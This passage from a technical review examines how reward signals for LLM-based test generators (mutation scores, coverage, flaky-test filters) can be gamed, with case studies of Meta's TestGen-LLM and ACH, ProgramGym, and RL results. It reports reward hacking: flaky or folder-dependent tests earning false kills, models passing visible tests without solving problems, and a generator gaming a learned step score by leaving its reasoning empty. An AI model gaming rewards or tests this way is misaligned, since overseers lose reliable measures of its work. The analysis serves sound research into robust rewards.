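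Berndt and colleagues suggest that the models relied on the examples more for SAP HANA because they hadn't seen its code in training. That is plausible, but the two systems differ in many other ways. The experiment also gave the models a very strong cue because every example contained the flaky assertion. In a normal project, fewer than 1% of the examples would be flaky, so the models would copy much less. Still, it makes sense to fix or remove flaky tests before using a test file as a prompt or as training data.

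### How a flaky test earns reward

Suppose a test detects none of 100 mutants but fails at random 5% of the time. It has a 95% chance of passing a single run on the reference. If it does, it then fails on about five of the mutants by chance, and the scorer counts those failures as kills. The flaky test therefore scores higher than a stable test that detects nothing, which gets no kills.

A flaky test can also appear to kill equivalent mutants. If 15 of the 100 mutants are equivalent, no valid suite can score above 85%. But a suite that kills the other 85 and includes this flaky test has a 54% chance of scoring above 85%, since 1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 0.54.

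Cordy and Papadakis (2019), in *FlakiMe*, measured the effect on real test suites by making every passing test in several Java projects fail at random 5% of the time. The median rise in mutation score ranged from 1.8 points for Commons Lang to 4.9 points for JFreeChart. Commons Lang's tests already killed 83% of the mutants and JFreeChart's only 33%, so JFreeChart had many more surviving mutants that random failures could falsely count as killed.

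Cordy and Papadakis describe the effect as modest. One reason is that their mutation tool, PIT, runs a test only against mutants on lines that the test covers. A scorer that runs every test against every mutant, as is common when the program is a single function, does not have this limit.

A few points can also matter more in training than in a report on a whole project. Take the basic reward that Huang and colleagues use, with a weight of 0.2 for passing and 0.8 for the mutation score. Suppose a suite has a single test that truly kills a share s of the mutants and also fails at random with probability p. If a failure on the reference earns nothing, the expected reward is

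(1 − p) × (0.2 + 0.8 × (s + (1 − s) × p))

A 5% random failure rate raises the reward from 0.28 to 0.30 for a test that kills 10% of the mutants, but lowers it from 0.60 to 0.59 for a test that kills half of them. A little flakiness raises the reward only when s, the share of mutants the test kills, is below 0.375, so the incentive disappears as tests improve.

GRPO can magnify a small false gain. If four suites pass but detect nothing, and one of them gets five false kills, the rewards are 0.24, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the flaky suite's advantage is +1.73. That is higher than the +1.67 for the suite that really killed 75% of the mutants in the earlier example.

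Flaky tests also distort rewards for marginal kills. In MIST-RL, Zhu and colleagues stop running a mutant once a test has killed it, so a false kill stays on the record. A later test that does detect the mutant gets no credit for it and may be penalized as redundant. A redundant test can also escape that penalty by being flaky. If 20 mutants are still alive, a test that fails at random in 5% of runs has a 64% chance of falsely killing at least one.

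The receipt test could earn far more than any of these. If the scorer runs the reference first and then runs the mutants in the same folder, the test passes on the reference and crashes on every mutant. It would get a perfect mutation score because every mutant, including the equivalent ones, would count as killed.

The way the reward is calculated gives models an incentive to write flaky tests, but no known study shows that reinforcement learning makes generated tests flakier. The effect would probably be small, because flaky tests are rare to begin with, so training would seldom sample one, and many training sets consist of self-contained, deterministic functions. Researchers could settle the question by collecting tests the model wrote before and after training, running each one many times on the reference code, and comparing the share that are flaky.

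### What repeat runs achieve

The obvious remedy is to run each test several times on the reference and reject it if it ever fails. If the failures are independent, a test that fails with probability p survives k runs with probability (1 − p)ᵏ:

| Failure rate | Survives 1 run | Survives 5 runs | Survives 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

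The five clean runs that Meta's TestGen-LLM requires therefore miss most of these flaky tests. It would take 299 runs to have a 95% chance of catching a test that fails 1% of the time.

For a reward, though, the rare failures matter less, because a test that fails 1% of the time gets only about one false kill per 100 mutants. What counts is the product of the two chances. On average, a test that detects nothing gets

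100 × (1 − p)ᵏ × p

false kills from 100 mutants. With one reference run, this is highest at a failure rate of 50%, where it reaches 25. With five runs, the best failure rate is 1/6 and the average is only 6.7.

The scorer can also rerun each kill and count it only if the test fails on the mutant a second time. This replaces p with p² in the formula. For a test that fails 5% of the time, the expected false kills drop from 5 to 0.25. But confirming kills does little about tests that fail very often, so the two kinds of rerun work best together:

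| Reference runs | Failures needed for a kill | Most false kills per 100 mutants, on average | Failure rate that gets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 6.7 | 17% |
| 1 | 2 | 14.8 | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 29% |

Four extra reference runs add little compute, since a test that already runs against 100 mutants needs 105 runs instead of 101. Confirming kills takes one more run per kill, so a test that kills 60 mutants needs 60 more runs.

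These calculations assume that failures are independent, but they often aren't. If a server is down or the machine is overloaded, a test may fail twice in a row for the same wrong reason. Timeouts are a particular risk because mutation tools usually count them as kills, and a slow test may time out only when the machine is busy. The receipt test fails every time on every mutant, so rerunning it to confirm the kills doesn't help. A second reference run in the same folder would expose the problem.

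Rerunning tests on the reference can't show whether they become flaky on the mutants either. In *Test Flimsiness*, Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2026) ran the test suite of each of 28 Python projects 12,000 times on the original code and 12,000 times across 300 mutants, with both kinds of run mixed in random order. In 15 projects, at least one mutant made a previously stable test flaky, though only 0.7% of all mutants did so. In one case, the mutation broke a sorting function so that some names tied, and their order then depended on how the computer listed the files.

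When a test fails only intermittently on the mutated code but never failed on the original, the failure is still good evidence that the mutation changed something. However, the reward depends on luck, and requiring two failures would often discard these genuine kills.

### Other remedies compared

The remaining remedies try to remove the source of the flakiness or to spot kills that can't be real.

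| Remedy | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random seeds and clocks | very low | threads, network, shared state |
| Shuffled test order | several runs of the suite | flakiness unrelated to order |
| A new process for every run | high | randomness, time, network, leftover files |
| Check that the test ran the changed line | low | random failures in tests that do run it |

If the scoring system fixes the random seed, `test_light_parcel` draws the same weight on every program and gets no false kills. It still fails 5% of the time for a developer who runs it without that seed, so the test itself also needs to set the seed.

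Shuffling the test order matters mainly for tests that people will keep. Gruber and colleagues found that 91% of Pynguin's flaky tests failed only when the order changed. Pynguin already reruns each new test once and drops assertions that no longer hold, but this can't reveal a dependence on order. Order-dependent tests may pass reliably in a scorer that always uses the same order, then break when a filter removes the test they depend on.

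In *Mitigating the Effects of Flaky Tests on Mutation Testing*, Shi, Bell and Marinov (2019) tested isolation and the line check on 30 Java projects. None of the tests failed in 17 runs of the original programs, but 22% of the statements had at least one test that ran them only some of the time. A coverage reward could therefore also vary by chance, even if every test always passes.

Shi, Bell and Marinov's modified version of PIT ignores a result if the test never reached the mutated code. This left the outcome unknown for 4% of the mutants, so the mutation score could be from 77.7% to 82.0%. Reruns and stronger isolation resolved 79% of the unknown cases. But starting a new process for each pair of test and mutant made each run about 52 times slower, so they recommend trying ordinary reruns first.

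In the `fee` example, the line check would remove false kills of M4 and M6, because `test_light_parcel` never runs the lines for members or invalid weights. It would not help with M1 or M2, whose changed lines run every time. It would probably help little with most small functions, because a typical call runs nearly every line.

A designer can also combine several measures, as EvoSuite does. It replaces random and clock calls, simulates files and the network, resets shared variables, and removes tests that fail when rerun. Together, these measures cut the share of flaky tests it generated from 1.45% to 0.41%. Gruber and colleagues switched them all on or off at once, so we can't tell from their result which ones mattered most. A container that starts every run with clean files would also deal with the receipt test.

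Recognising flaky tests by reading them would take even fewer resources. Berndt and Kessel (2026), in *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, found that three language models struggled to do this. They also examined 50 tests by hand and found that the code didn't always contain enough information for a person to decide. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) reports that models found nearly all flaky tests in a benchmark limited to types that are usually visible in the code. Such a filter could catch a random weight without a seed or a query without `ORDER BY`, but a scorer would still need reruns to catch the rest.

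## Industrial filters at Meta and what passes through them

TestGen-LLM is a tool that Meta built to add tests to its Instagram and Facebook apps for Android. Two of Meta's internal language models write the tests, which then go through three automatic filters, one of which runs tests repeatedly. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda et al., 2024) describes how the tool works and what happened when engineers used it in late 2023. The tool doesn't train either model on the results, so the weak tests that get through show what the filters miss, but not what a model would learn if it were trained on those results.

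### How TestGen-LLM works

TestGen-LLM starts from a class of tests that developers have already written in Kotlin, a language for Android apps, and tries to extend it:

1. It puts the existing test class into a prompt, usually with the code that the class tests, and asks a model for an extended version.
2. It builds each new test and discards those that don't compile.
3. It runs each remaining test five times and discards any that fails even once.
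4. It measures line coverage and discards any test that runs no line beyond those the existing tests already run.
5. It submits each surviving test as a separate code change, with a report of the added coverage, and an engineer accepts or rejects it.

Alshahwan and colleagues discard any test that fails in step 3, even though it may have found a bug, because a wrong assertion is more likely and the tool can't distinguish the two.

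The first version applied step 4 to the test class as a whole. One accepted change contained four tests that differed only superficially, so the tool now measures what each test adds. The models also often repeated a test under a new name, and a later version removes these copies by comparing the text.

The tool has four main prompts:

| Prompt | What the model receives | What it has to write |
|---|---|---|
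| `extend_test` | test class only | tests for extra corner cases |
| `extend_coverage` (default) | test class and tested code | tests that increase coverage |
| `corner_cases` | test class and tested code | tests for missed corner cases that increase coverage |
| `statement_to_complete` | test class and tested code | the continuation of a text that introduces a more complete test class |

None of the prompts mentions assertions.

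### What the percentages count

Alshahwan and colleagues first evaluated the tool on 86 test classes from two Instagram products, using both models and all four prompts. For 75% of the classes, the tool produced at least one new test that built. For 57%, at least one test also passed reliably, and for 25%, at least one also added coverage.

The paper's abstract presents these figures as shares of test cases, but in the results section they are shares of classes. The difference is large because the tool makes many attempts for each class. Only about 4% of individual attempts passed all three filters.

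The drop from 57% to 25% means that for about a third of the classes, the models wrote reliable tests but none that ran a new line. Some of those tests were presumably duplicates, but others may have been useful.

Meta then used the tool in three "test-a-thons", events in which engineers set time aside for testing:

| Event | Submitted | Accepted | Rejected or abandoned | Not reviewed | Withdrawn |
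|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, November 2023 | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Instagram, December 2023 | 42 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Facebook, December 2023 | 280 | 144 | 64 | 61 | 11 |
| Total | 339 | 196 | 69 | 61 | 13 |

According to the abstract, the tool improved 11.5% of the classes it was applied to, and engineers accepted 73% of its recommendations. The body of the paper gives 196 improved classes out of 1,979, or 10%. Since 196 is also the total number of accepted tests, a class seems to count as "improved" if an engineer accepted a test for it.

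Engineers accepted 196 of the 265 tests that they either accepted or rejected (74%), which roughly matches the 73%. They accepted 58% of all the tests submitted.

### What gets through the filters

Suppose the existing suite for `fee` contains only `assert fee(5, False) == 5`, which runs five of the function's eight lines. The filters would treat these candidates as follows, taking each one separately:

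| Candidate | Passes every run | Runs a new line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assert fee(12, True) == 4.5` | yes | yes | kept |
| `assert fee(12, True) is not None` | yes | yes | kept |
| `fee(12, True)` | yes | yes | kept |
| `assert fee(12, True) == 9` | no | not measured | discarded |
| `assert fee(7, False) == 5` | yes | no | discarded |

The filters remove the test with the wrong price and the near-duplicate, but they don't distinguish between the first three tests. The order in which tests are accepted also matters, because TestGen-LLM compares each candidate with all the tests already in place. If an engineer accepts the bare-call test first, the exact test no longer covers any new lines, and the coverage filter discards it.

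At least 2 of the 59 tests submitted at the Instagram events passed all three filters without checking a result. Engineers rejected one at each event because it had no assertion. In the November case, the function under test was only partly written, and the model had left a "TODO" comment where the assertion should go. The paper does not explain why Facebook engineers rejected or abandoned 64 tests.

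Alshahwan and colleagues saw other tests of this kind, including a series for one class in which each test ran a substantial function that no earlier test had run. Meta didn't add them to its code. The researchers argue that such tests could still be valuable, because a crash would make them fail and an engineer could easily add the missing assertion. That seems right, provided somebody does add it.

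Reviewers can easily notice a missing assertion, but a weak one like `is not None` makes a test look finished. The paper doesn't report how many accepted tests contained such an assertion.

The amount of coverage a test adds is also a poor measure of how much it checks. One November test covered 1,326 additional lines, 91% of the total for all 17 tests, while the median test added 2.5. A single test is unlikely to check the results of more than a thousand lines.

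Weak tests could also spread. Alshahwan and colleagues found that the models closely copy the style of the existing test class, including outdated habits. Engineers liked this because the new tests fitted in. But once a test class contains several trivial assertions, the next prompt includes them as examples.

### ACH: requiring a kill instead of a new line

The coverage filter also discards good tests. Suppose the `fee` suite checks the exact price at weight 12 for a member and expects a ValueError at weight −1. These two tests run every line but miss M1, which changes `weight > 0` to `weight >= 0`. A test that expects a ValueError at weight 0 would kill M1, but TestGen-LLM would discard it because the test runs no new line.

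*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) reports on the use of Meta's later system, ACH (Automated Compliance Hardener), in late 2024. ACH requires each new test to kill a mutant that no existing test kills, but the test doesn't have to add coverage.

The mutants imitate privacy bugs. ACH prompts Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with a description of a privacy concern and the code change behind a past bug. The model rewrites a class so that its methods contain similar bugs. ACH keeps the rewritten class only if it builds and passes all the existing tests, which means developers would not have noticed the bugs.

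Next, ACH removes mutants that are identical to the original and uses the model to judge whether the others behave differently from it. For each remaining mutant, the model receives both versions of the class, with comments marking the bugs, and writes tests that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant. A slightly modified TestGen-LLM then checks that the tests build, pass consistently and kill the mutant.

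| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Classes | 10,795 |
| Mutants written | 31,677 |
| Mutants that build and pass the existing tests | 9,095 |
| Mutants left after the equivalence checks | 4,660 |
| New tests that kill a mutant | 571 |
| New tests that kill a mutant but add no line coverage | 277 |

A line-coverage filter would have discarded 277 of the 571 tests, or 49%, even though each detects a fault that all the existing tests miss. The share discarded ranged from 21% for Oculus, Meta's virtual-reality headsets, to 71% for its wearable devices. Foster and colleagues treat the overall figure as an upper bound on the faults that coverage would miss, since a different test might add coverage and detect the same fault.

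In a comparison with ACH, TestGen-LLM produced tests for 32% of the classes and killed an estimated 2.4% of the non-equivalent mutants. ACH produced tests for 5% of the classes but killed 15% of those mutants. The comparison favours ACH because its model saw the mutants before writing the tests.

Much of TestGen-LLM's low score comes from the classes it produced no test for, which contained 70% of the mutants it missed. But the same figures imply that even in classes where it did produce a test, it killed only about 7% of the mutants. So adding coverage to a class did little to detect these particular faults.

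### What a kill still doesn't guarantee

A test can pass ACH's filter by killing a mutant through a crash. Before the first review at Messenger, Foster and colleagues examined 60 generated tests. Ten concerned only null pointer exceptions, which are crashes caused by a missing object, and eight of those added no coverage.

The prompt also asks for a bug in every method of the class. If the model does this, a test can kill the mutant by detecting just one of these bugs, which may be the easiest to catch.

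ACH also treats the current code as correct, so it can't detect existing bugs. Foster and colleagues leave detecting them as an open problem.

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), a later paper on Meta's testing research, explains that Meta developed the mutation-guided approach to go beyond coverage. It says each test is guaranteed to find at least one potential future fault that no existing test catches. This is a stronger guarantee than a newly covered line, but the fault is the planted mutant, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the bugs that developers will actually introduce.

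### Detecting equivalent mutants in practice

Equivalent mutants do little harm in a filter like ACH because, flaky tests aside, it never proposes a test based on one. Engineers review only the tests, so they never have to judge whether a mutant is equivalent. ACH does use computing time trying to kill equivalent mutants.

To save some of that time, ACH's *equivalence detector* uses the model to judge whether two versions of a class always do the same thing. Foster and colleagues checked 381 mutants from four products by hand and found that 36% were equivalent. They measured the detector's *precision* (the share of mutants labelled equivalent that really are) and its *recall* (the share of equivalent mutants that it finds).

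| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, ignoring "unsure" answers | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Model alone, treating "unsure" as equivalent | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Also counting mutants with identical text | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Also removing added comments before the comparison | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On its own, the detector model missed about half of the equivalent mutants, largely because of misleading comments. In 93 of the 381 mutants, the model that was supposed to plant a bug had only added comments. One comment described a bug that skips a check for inactive users, but the code hadn't changed. Such a comment could easily lead the detector to label the mutant as different from the original.

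Once ACH strips the added comments, these mutants are identical to the original, so a simple text comparison finds them. Most of the improvement comes from this comparison. Foster and colleagues say the high scores reflect the kind of mutants in their sample, nearly all of which were either obviously different from the original or obviously equivalent to it. Only 10 of the 381 took a person noticeably longer to judge.

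The detector might do much worse on mutants from a traditional tool. Recognising M2 in the `fee` example as equivalent requires working out that the surcharge at weight 10 is zero, and removing comments doesn't help with that.

The hand labels also use a lenient standard. Foster and colleagues counted a mutant as non-equivalent if it changed a value inside the program, even if that change never reached the output. A unit test that checks only the output can't kill such a mutant, so the true share of unkillable mutants may be higher than 36%.

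For ACH's equivalent-mutant detector, high precision matters more than high recall, because wrongly discarding a mutant could lose a useful test, while keeping an equivalent one only wastes time. A designer who used the detector for a reward would also need high recall, because the equivalent mutants it misses lower the maximum possible mutation score.

### What reviewer acceptance shows

Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed ACH's tests in December 2024. They decided whether to accept each test and rated most of the tests for relevance to privacy.

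| Product | Tests reviewed | Accepted | Definitely or possibly related to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 91 | 50 | 35 of 90 rated |
| Messenger | 100 | 90 | 28 of 85 rated |
| Total | 191 | 140 (73%) | 63 of 175 rated (36%) |

Only 15 of the 175 rated tests were definitely related to privacy, while 64 were definitely unrelated. Yet every test had killed a mutant generated by prompting for a privacy bug. A kill therefore doesn't show that a test checks for the type of fault named in the prompt. Either the mutant wasn't a privacy bug, or the test detected it through an unrelated change in behaviour.

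Acceptance does suggest that a test was readable, fitted the existing style and did something worthwhile, because an engineer who knows the code read it and was willing to keep it. Several WhatsApp engineers asked for more tests to review. They also caught problems that the automatic filters had missed, such as outdated programming interfaces. TestGen-LLM's reviewers rejected tests for a function that only returns a stored value, and tests that checked several things at once.

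But acceptance depends partly on the score. The engineers who reviewed ACH's first 30 tests asked for coverage figures, and ACH then started reporting added coverage. At the test-a-thons, engineers tended to accept tests that added coverage of non-trivial code or handled a tricky corner case, and to reject tests that added no coverage or covered only trivial code. A misleading coverage figure can therefore mislead the reviewer too.

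Acceptance also depends heavily on the circumstances. WhatsApp engineers accepted 55% of the tests and Messenger engineers 90%, although the WhatsApp group rated slightly more of them as relevant to privacy. Foster and colleagues suggest that the teams have different cultures. Two TestGen-LLM researchers checked the December Instagram tests before passing them on, and engineers accepted 36 of the 40 they decided on. The Facebook tests did not get this check, and their acceptance rate was 69%. So the 73% reported for both tools doesn't show that their tests are equally good.

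Neither acceptance figure measures whether the tests later caught bugs. A more direct experiment would replace the exact assertions in some tests with `is not None`, mix those tests with the normal ones without telling the reviewers, and compare the acceptance rates.

### Running the tests on real code changes

Meta has since tested its filters against real changes. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated tests that passed on the code before a proposed change, then ran them on the changed code. If a test now fails, they call it a *weak catch*. The failure may be due to a bug, or the developer may have changed the behaviour on purpose.

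| Method | Tests | Weak catches |
|---|---|---|
| TestGen-LLM without the coverage filter | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) |
| TestGen-LLM with the coverage filter | 1,440 | 14 (1.0%) |
| ACH | 754 | 6 (0.8%) |
| Model sees the change and treats it as a mutant | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) |
| Model infers the purpose of the change and what could go wrong | 811 | 52 (6.4%) |

Tests that had to add coverage were half as likely to react to a real change. ACH's tests did no better, though six catches are too few for a firm comparison. Unlike the last two methods, both tools write tests without information about the next change, so a low rate isn't surprising.

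More weak catches don't necessarily mean better tests. Becker and colleagues examined 600 weak catches by hand to find common causes of false alarms. Some tests required a function to call another a certain number of times, or expected items in a particular order when the order didn't matter. Others used incorrect *mocks*, stand-ins for other parts of the program. As long as the code stays the same, an over-specific test can pass five runs and add coverage, so TestGen-LLM's filters don't remove it.

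Meta also contacted 41 engineers about suspicious failures, and eight confirmed a bug. Four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. These reports came from an earlier period than the TestGen-LLM comparison, so they don't show whether removing the coverage filter catches more real bugs.

Becker and colleagues used reviewers' decisions on code changes to evaluate their automatic judges of test failures. They acknowledge that these decisions are an imperfect guide, because accepted changes may contain bugs and developers abandon changes for many reasons besides bugs.

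### ProgramGym's four checks

*ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter automatic checks on generated tests. It creates training tasks in which a coding model must rebuild a program from its documentation and a runnable copy, without the source code. Another language model writes the tests that score the rebuilt program, so a weak test would give credit for a bad one.

ProgramGym keeps a test only if it gets through four checks:

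- *Pass check:* the test passes on the original program.
- *Double check:* two separate runs give the same result.
- *Dummy check:* the test fails on a dummy program that produces no meaningful output.
- *Weak-assert check:* a program that scans the test's code for 37 known problems finds no serious one.

The first two checks resemble TestGen-LLM's second filter, with two runs instead of five. The dummy check is new. For `fee`, it would mean replacing the function with one that always returns `None`:

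| Test | Result on the dummy | Dummy check |
|---|---|---|
| `fee(12, True)` | passes | discards it |
| `assert fee(12, True) == fee(12, True)` | passes, since both sides are `None` | discards it |
| Weak zero-weight test with `try` and `except` | passes | discards it |
| `assert fee(12, True) is not None` | fails | keeps it |
| `assert fee(12, True) == 4.5` | fails | keeps it |

The dummy works like a single, very crude mutant. It exposes missing assertions, suppressed errors and many self-confirming tests with one extra run per test, while a full mutation analysis might need a hundred. But it can't distinguish a trivial assertion from an exact one if the dummy violates both.

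The weak-assert check covers part of this gap. ProgramGym's tests run whole programs, so the nearest equivalent of `is not None` is a test that only checks whether the output is non-empty. The scan discards tests whose assertions check only the output's length, whether it consists of digits, or the exit code. It also discards tests without assertions, tests that search for a generic word such as "success", and tests with assertions inside an `if` that has no `else`.

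Other patterns only trigger a warning, and the test stays in. These include searching for a very short piece of text, accepting either of two results, and names or comments suggesting that the model wrote the test just to raise coverage. Yang and colleagues had good reason to watch for the last one, because their system gives the model a list of lines its tests haven't run and asks for more tests until coverage reaches a threshold or the rounds run out. The resulting collection has 665,512 tests for 1,648 programs, with average coverage of 73%.

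A fixed list of patterns can still miss weak tests. A test that only looks for a distinctive heading in the output could pass all four checks, because the original prints the heading and the dummy doesn't. A coding model could then pass the test by printing the heading without doing the calculations below it. This loophole is a prediction. Running mutants of the original programs against a sample of the tests would show how common such gaps are.

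Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on successful attempts at these tasks. After training, it passed an average of 43% of tests on ProgramBench, a separate benchmark of the same kind, up from 35%. They compared the trained model with the untrained one, so the gain doesn't show how much the four checks contributed.

The dummy check would be easy to add to a filter like TestGen-LLM. After the five runs, the tool could replace the tested method with one that returns a default value and discard any test that still passes. This would probably have removed the two Instagram tests that had no assertions before an engineer had to read them.

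## Whether reward gains carry over to other faults

Training a test generator on a score usually raises that score. Developers also need the tests to find faults that weren't used to calculate the reward.

### What would count as a Goodhart effect

Suppose researchers reward a test generator for killing mutants and save a copy of the model every 40 training steps. They have each copy write tests for the same new functions, then measure the mutation score, calculated as in training, and the share of real bugs the tests detect. If later copies have higher mutation scores but detect fewer real bugs, that is a Goodhart effect.

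If detection only stalls, the evidence is weaker, because the remaining bugs may be too hard for the model. Researchers could check this by training a second copy of the model with a different reward. If the second copy detects more of the bugs, the first still had room to improve.

Two other problems can look like a Goodhart effect:

- *Poor generalisation to new programs.* A model may learn to test the kind of program in its training data and do badly on other kinds. Its mutation score then stalls or falls on the new programs too. With a Goodhart effect, the mutation score rises on those programs and only the independent measure lags behind.
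- *Weak tests that predate training.* If trivial assertions are as common in the first copy of the model as in the last, the reward didn't cause them.

A clear test therefore needs results from before and after training, with both kinds of fault planted or found in the same programs.

### Ockhamareto's other four benchmarks

The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained their models on library functions and also tested them on four other benchmarks. HumanEval+ has 164 short programming problems, MBPP+ has 399, and TestGenEval-Lite uses modules from large open-source projects such as Django and scikit-learn. The faults in these three are mutants from cosmic-ray, the tool that also supplied the training reward. The fourth benchmark, CodeContests, consists of programming-competition problems, and its faults are wrong programs that human contestants submitted.

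This table shows the share of faults that each model's first five tests detected, with the main benchmark, ULT, for comparison:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Plain GRPO | MIST-RL | Ockhamareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULT | 14.5% | 18.9% | 31.3% | 49.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 69.1% | 69.2% | 74.5% | 81.6% |
| MBPP+ | 58.5% | 57.9% | 64.0% | 67.8% |
| CodeContests | 11.6% | 10.0% | 32.4% | 44.6% |
| TestGenEval-Lite | 16.6% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 23.1% |

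And this one shows the share of tests that passed on the reference implementation:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Plain GRPO | MIST-RL | Ockhamareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 86.2% | 86.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| MBPP+ | 78.6% | 78.4% | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| CodeContests | 13.8% | 21.2% | 64.1% | 61.5% |
| TestGenEval-Lite | 46.7% | 76.7% | 85.0% | 57.6% |

Plain GRPO improved fault detection on ULT, made almost no difference on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and lowered it on the last two benchmarks, even though more of its tests passed there. This is suspicious, because a model that only made fewer mistakes should detect more faults. The passing tests probably checked less or repeated each other more.

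This trade raises the model's reward. With weights of 0.2 for passing and 0.8 for the mutation score, the TestGenEval-Lite averages give a reward of 0.23 before training and 0.26 after, because the 30-point rise in passing tests outweighs the 3-point fall in mutation score. But both measures are parts of the same reward, and TestGenEval-Lite has no real faults, so the result doesn't show that mutant kills have stopped tracking real faults.

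CodeContests does contain human errors, but the type of program changed along with the type of fault. A model trained on library functions may be bad at testing competition problems. Huang and colleagues could separate the two explanations by mutating the correct CodeContests solutions and running the same test suites on the mutants. If plain GRPO raised the mutation score there while detecting fewer human errors, that would be a Goodhart effect. If both measures fell, poor generalisation would be the better explanation.

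The five-test limit also complicates the results, because plain GRPO's reward depended on the whole suite, and its suites on ULT were much longer than five tests. The reward didn't favor putting the best tests first, so the model's full suites might have improved even where the first five tests got worse.

MIST-RL and Ockhamareto, whose rewards also discourage redundant tests, improved on every benchmark. Ockhamareto gained 33 points on human errors, almost as much as the 35 points it gained on ULT's mutants, so training on mutant kills can improve the detection of faults that people make. Much of the gain on CodeContests probably came from writing far more tests that pass. The higher pass rate can't explain all of the gain, though, because MIST-RL's tests passed slightly more often than Ockhamareto's but detected 12 points fewer faults.

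### How much could be chance

Huang and colleagues don't report confidence intervals or the number of problems they used from CodeContests or TestGenEval-Lite. For TestGenEval-Lite, they kept only the tasks for which every model wrote at least one passing test.

An average score p over n problems has a standard error of at most

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The choice of problems creates an uncertainty of 3.6 points in the untrained model's HumanEval+ score. Plain GRPO's gain of 0.1 points is too small to distinguish from that uncertainty, but Ockhamareto's gain of 12.5 points is too large for the choice of problems to explain.

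The fall from 11.6% to 10.0% on CodeContests is harder to judge. In the worst case, where each suite detects all of a problem's faults or none and the two models' results are unrelated, a fall of this size would need about 2,900 problems to reach the usual 5% significance level. The number needed is probably lower, because suites can detect some of a problem's faults and both models wrote tests for the same problems.

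These calculations cover only the choice of problems. Retraining the same model with a different random seed can also change the result, and Huang and colleagues report no repeat runs. *hacktrace* (2026) shows how large that variation can be in a related experiment, where models write programs and may learn to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. In one setting, seven of ten runs ended with at least 90% of programs passing the visible tests and under 2% passing all the tests. Two other runs collapsed and produced no working programs, and one ended without signs of hacking. In a second setting, seven runs showed no hacking, two showed hacking and one collapsed. A single run in either setting could have produced any of the three outcomes.

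### MIST-RL's tests as judges of programs

Zhu and colleagues tested MIST-RL on *reranking* (choosing the best of several candidate programs), a task outside its reward. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 10 or 20 programs for each HumanEval+ problem. A test generator then wrote test suites for these programs. Each program got one vote for every suite it passed, and the program with the most votes was chosen.

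| Test generator | Mutation score | Correct winner, 10 candidates | Correct winner, 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRM-8B | 45.5% | 45.73% | 61.59% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.7% | 44.51% | 55.49% |
| MIST-RL | 74.0% | 48.78% | 62.80% |
| Perfect choice | – | 70.12% | 75.00% |

A program picked at random is correct about 22.5% of the time. Even perfect selection fails when no candidate is correct.

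MIST-RL improved reranking accuracy over CodeRM-8B, its starting model, by 3.05 percentage points with 10 candidates and 1.21 points with 20. The faults in this task are mistakes a language model made, so the result is some evidence that the gain from training extends beyond planted mutants.

The gain is small, however. With 164 problems, 3.05 points is five problems and 1.21 points is two. Even if MIST-RL did better on five problems and worse on none, a split that lopsided would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

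Training closed 52% of the gap between CodeRM-8B's mutation score and 100%, but only about 13% of the gap between its reranking accuracy with 10 candidates and that of a perfect choice. Some of this difference may arise because, in reranking, the test generator writes each suite for a candidate program that could be wrong, whereas in training it was always given a correct one.

A higher mutation score doesn't guarantee that a model's tests are better at picking out correct programs. Qwen3-14B's mutation score was 13 points higher than CodeRM-8B's, and slightly more of its tests passed on correct programs, but it was worse at reranking. With 20 candidates, it chose correctly on ten fewer problems.

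Reranking results also depend on whether the tests are correct, because one wrong test makes a whole suite reject correct programs. MIST-RL's tests passed on the reference implementation more often than CodeRM-8B's (75% compared with 71%), so part of its gain could come from writing fewer wrong tests.

### A learned score that a test generator gamed

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains a clearer case of gaming. Its method, SCALF, trains a model to read a programming problem and a faulty solution, reason in several steps, and write one input with its expected output. The basic reward gives one point if the input exposes the fault and another if the expected output is correct.

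They also trained a second model to score each reasoning step. It agreed with human judgements on 77% of steps. When they added these scores to the reward for every output, the test generator began to skip the reasoning. In one example, it kept all the required headings, wrote "Logical flaw." under the first and left the others empty.

Gan and colleagues then compared different rules for adding the step scores, using 437 new tasks:

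| Reward | Correct output | Correct and exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Results of running the test only | 81.7% | 25.2% |
| Step scores added to every output | 78.3% | 23.3% |
| Step scores added if the test meets either goal | 80.3% | 24.0% |
| Step scores added only if the test meets both goals | 84.2% | 27.7% |

Adding the step scores to every output made the tests worse on both measures. This nearly meets the criterion for a Goodhart effect, because the researchers trained the same model with and without the extra score and judged both versions by running their tests. But the model trained with the extra score succeeded on only eight fewer tasks, and there seems to have been only one run per reward. The researchers also don't report how the step scores changed during training, so we can't tell whether the rewarded score rose as the tests got worse.

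This kind of failure could occur if a developer used RM-RF's predictions as a reward. This failure shows that a test generator can learn to exploit a learned score, but it is little evidence about coverage or mutant kills, which come from running the tests. The best rule in the table also relies on running the tests, since a model gets the step scores only after writing a successful test.

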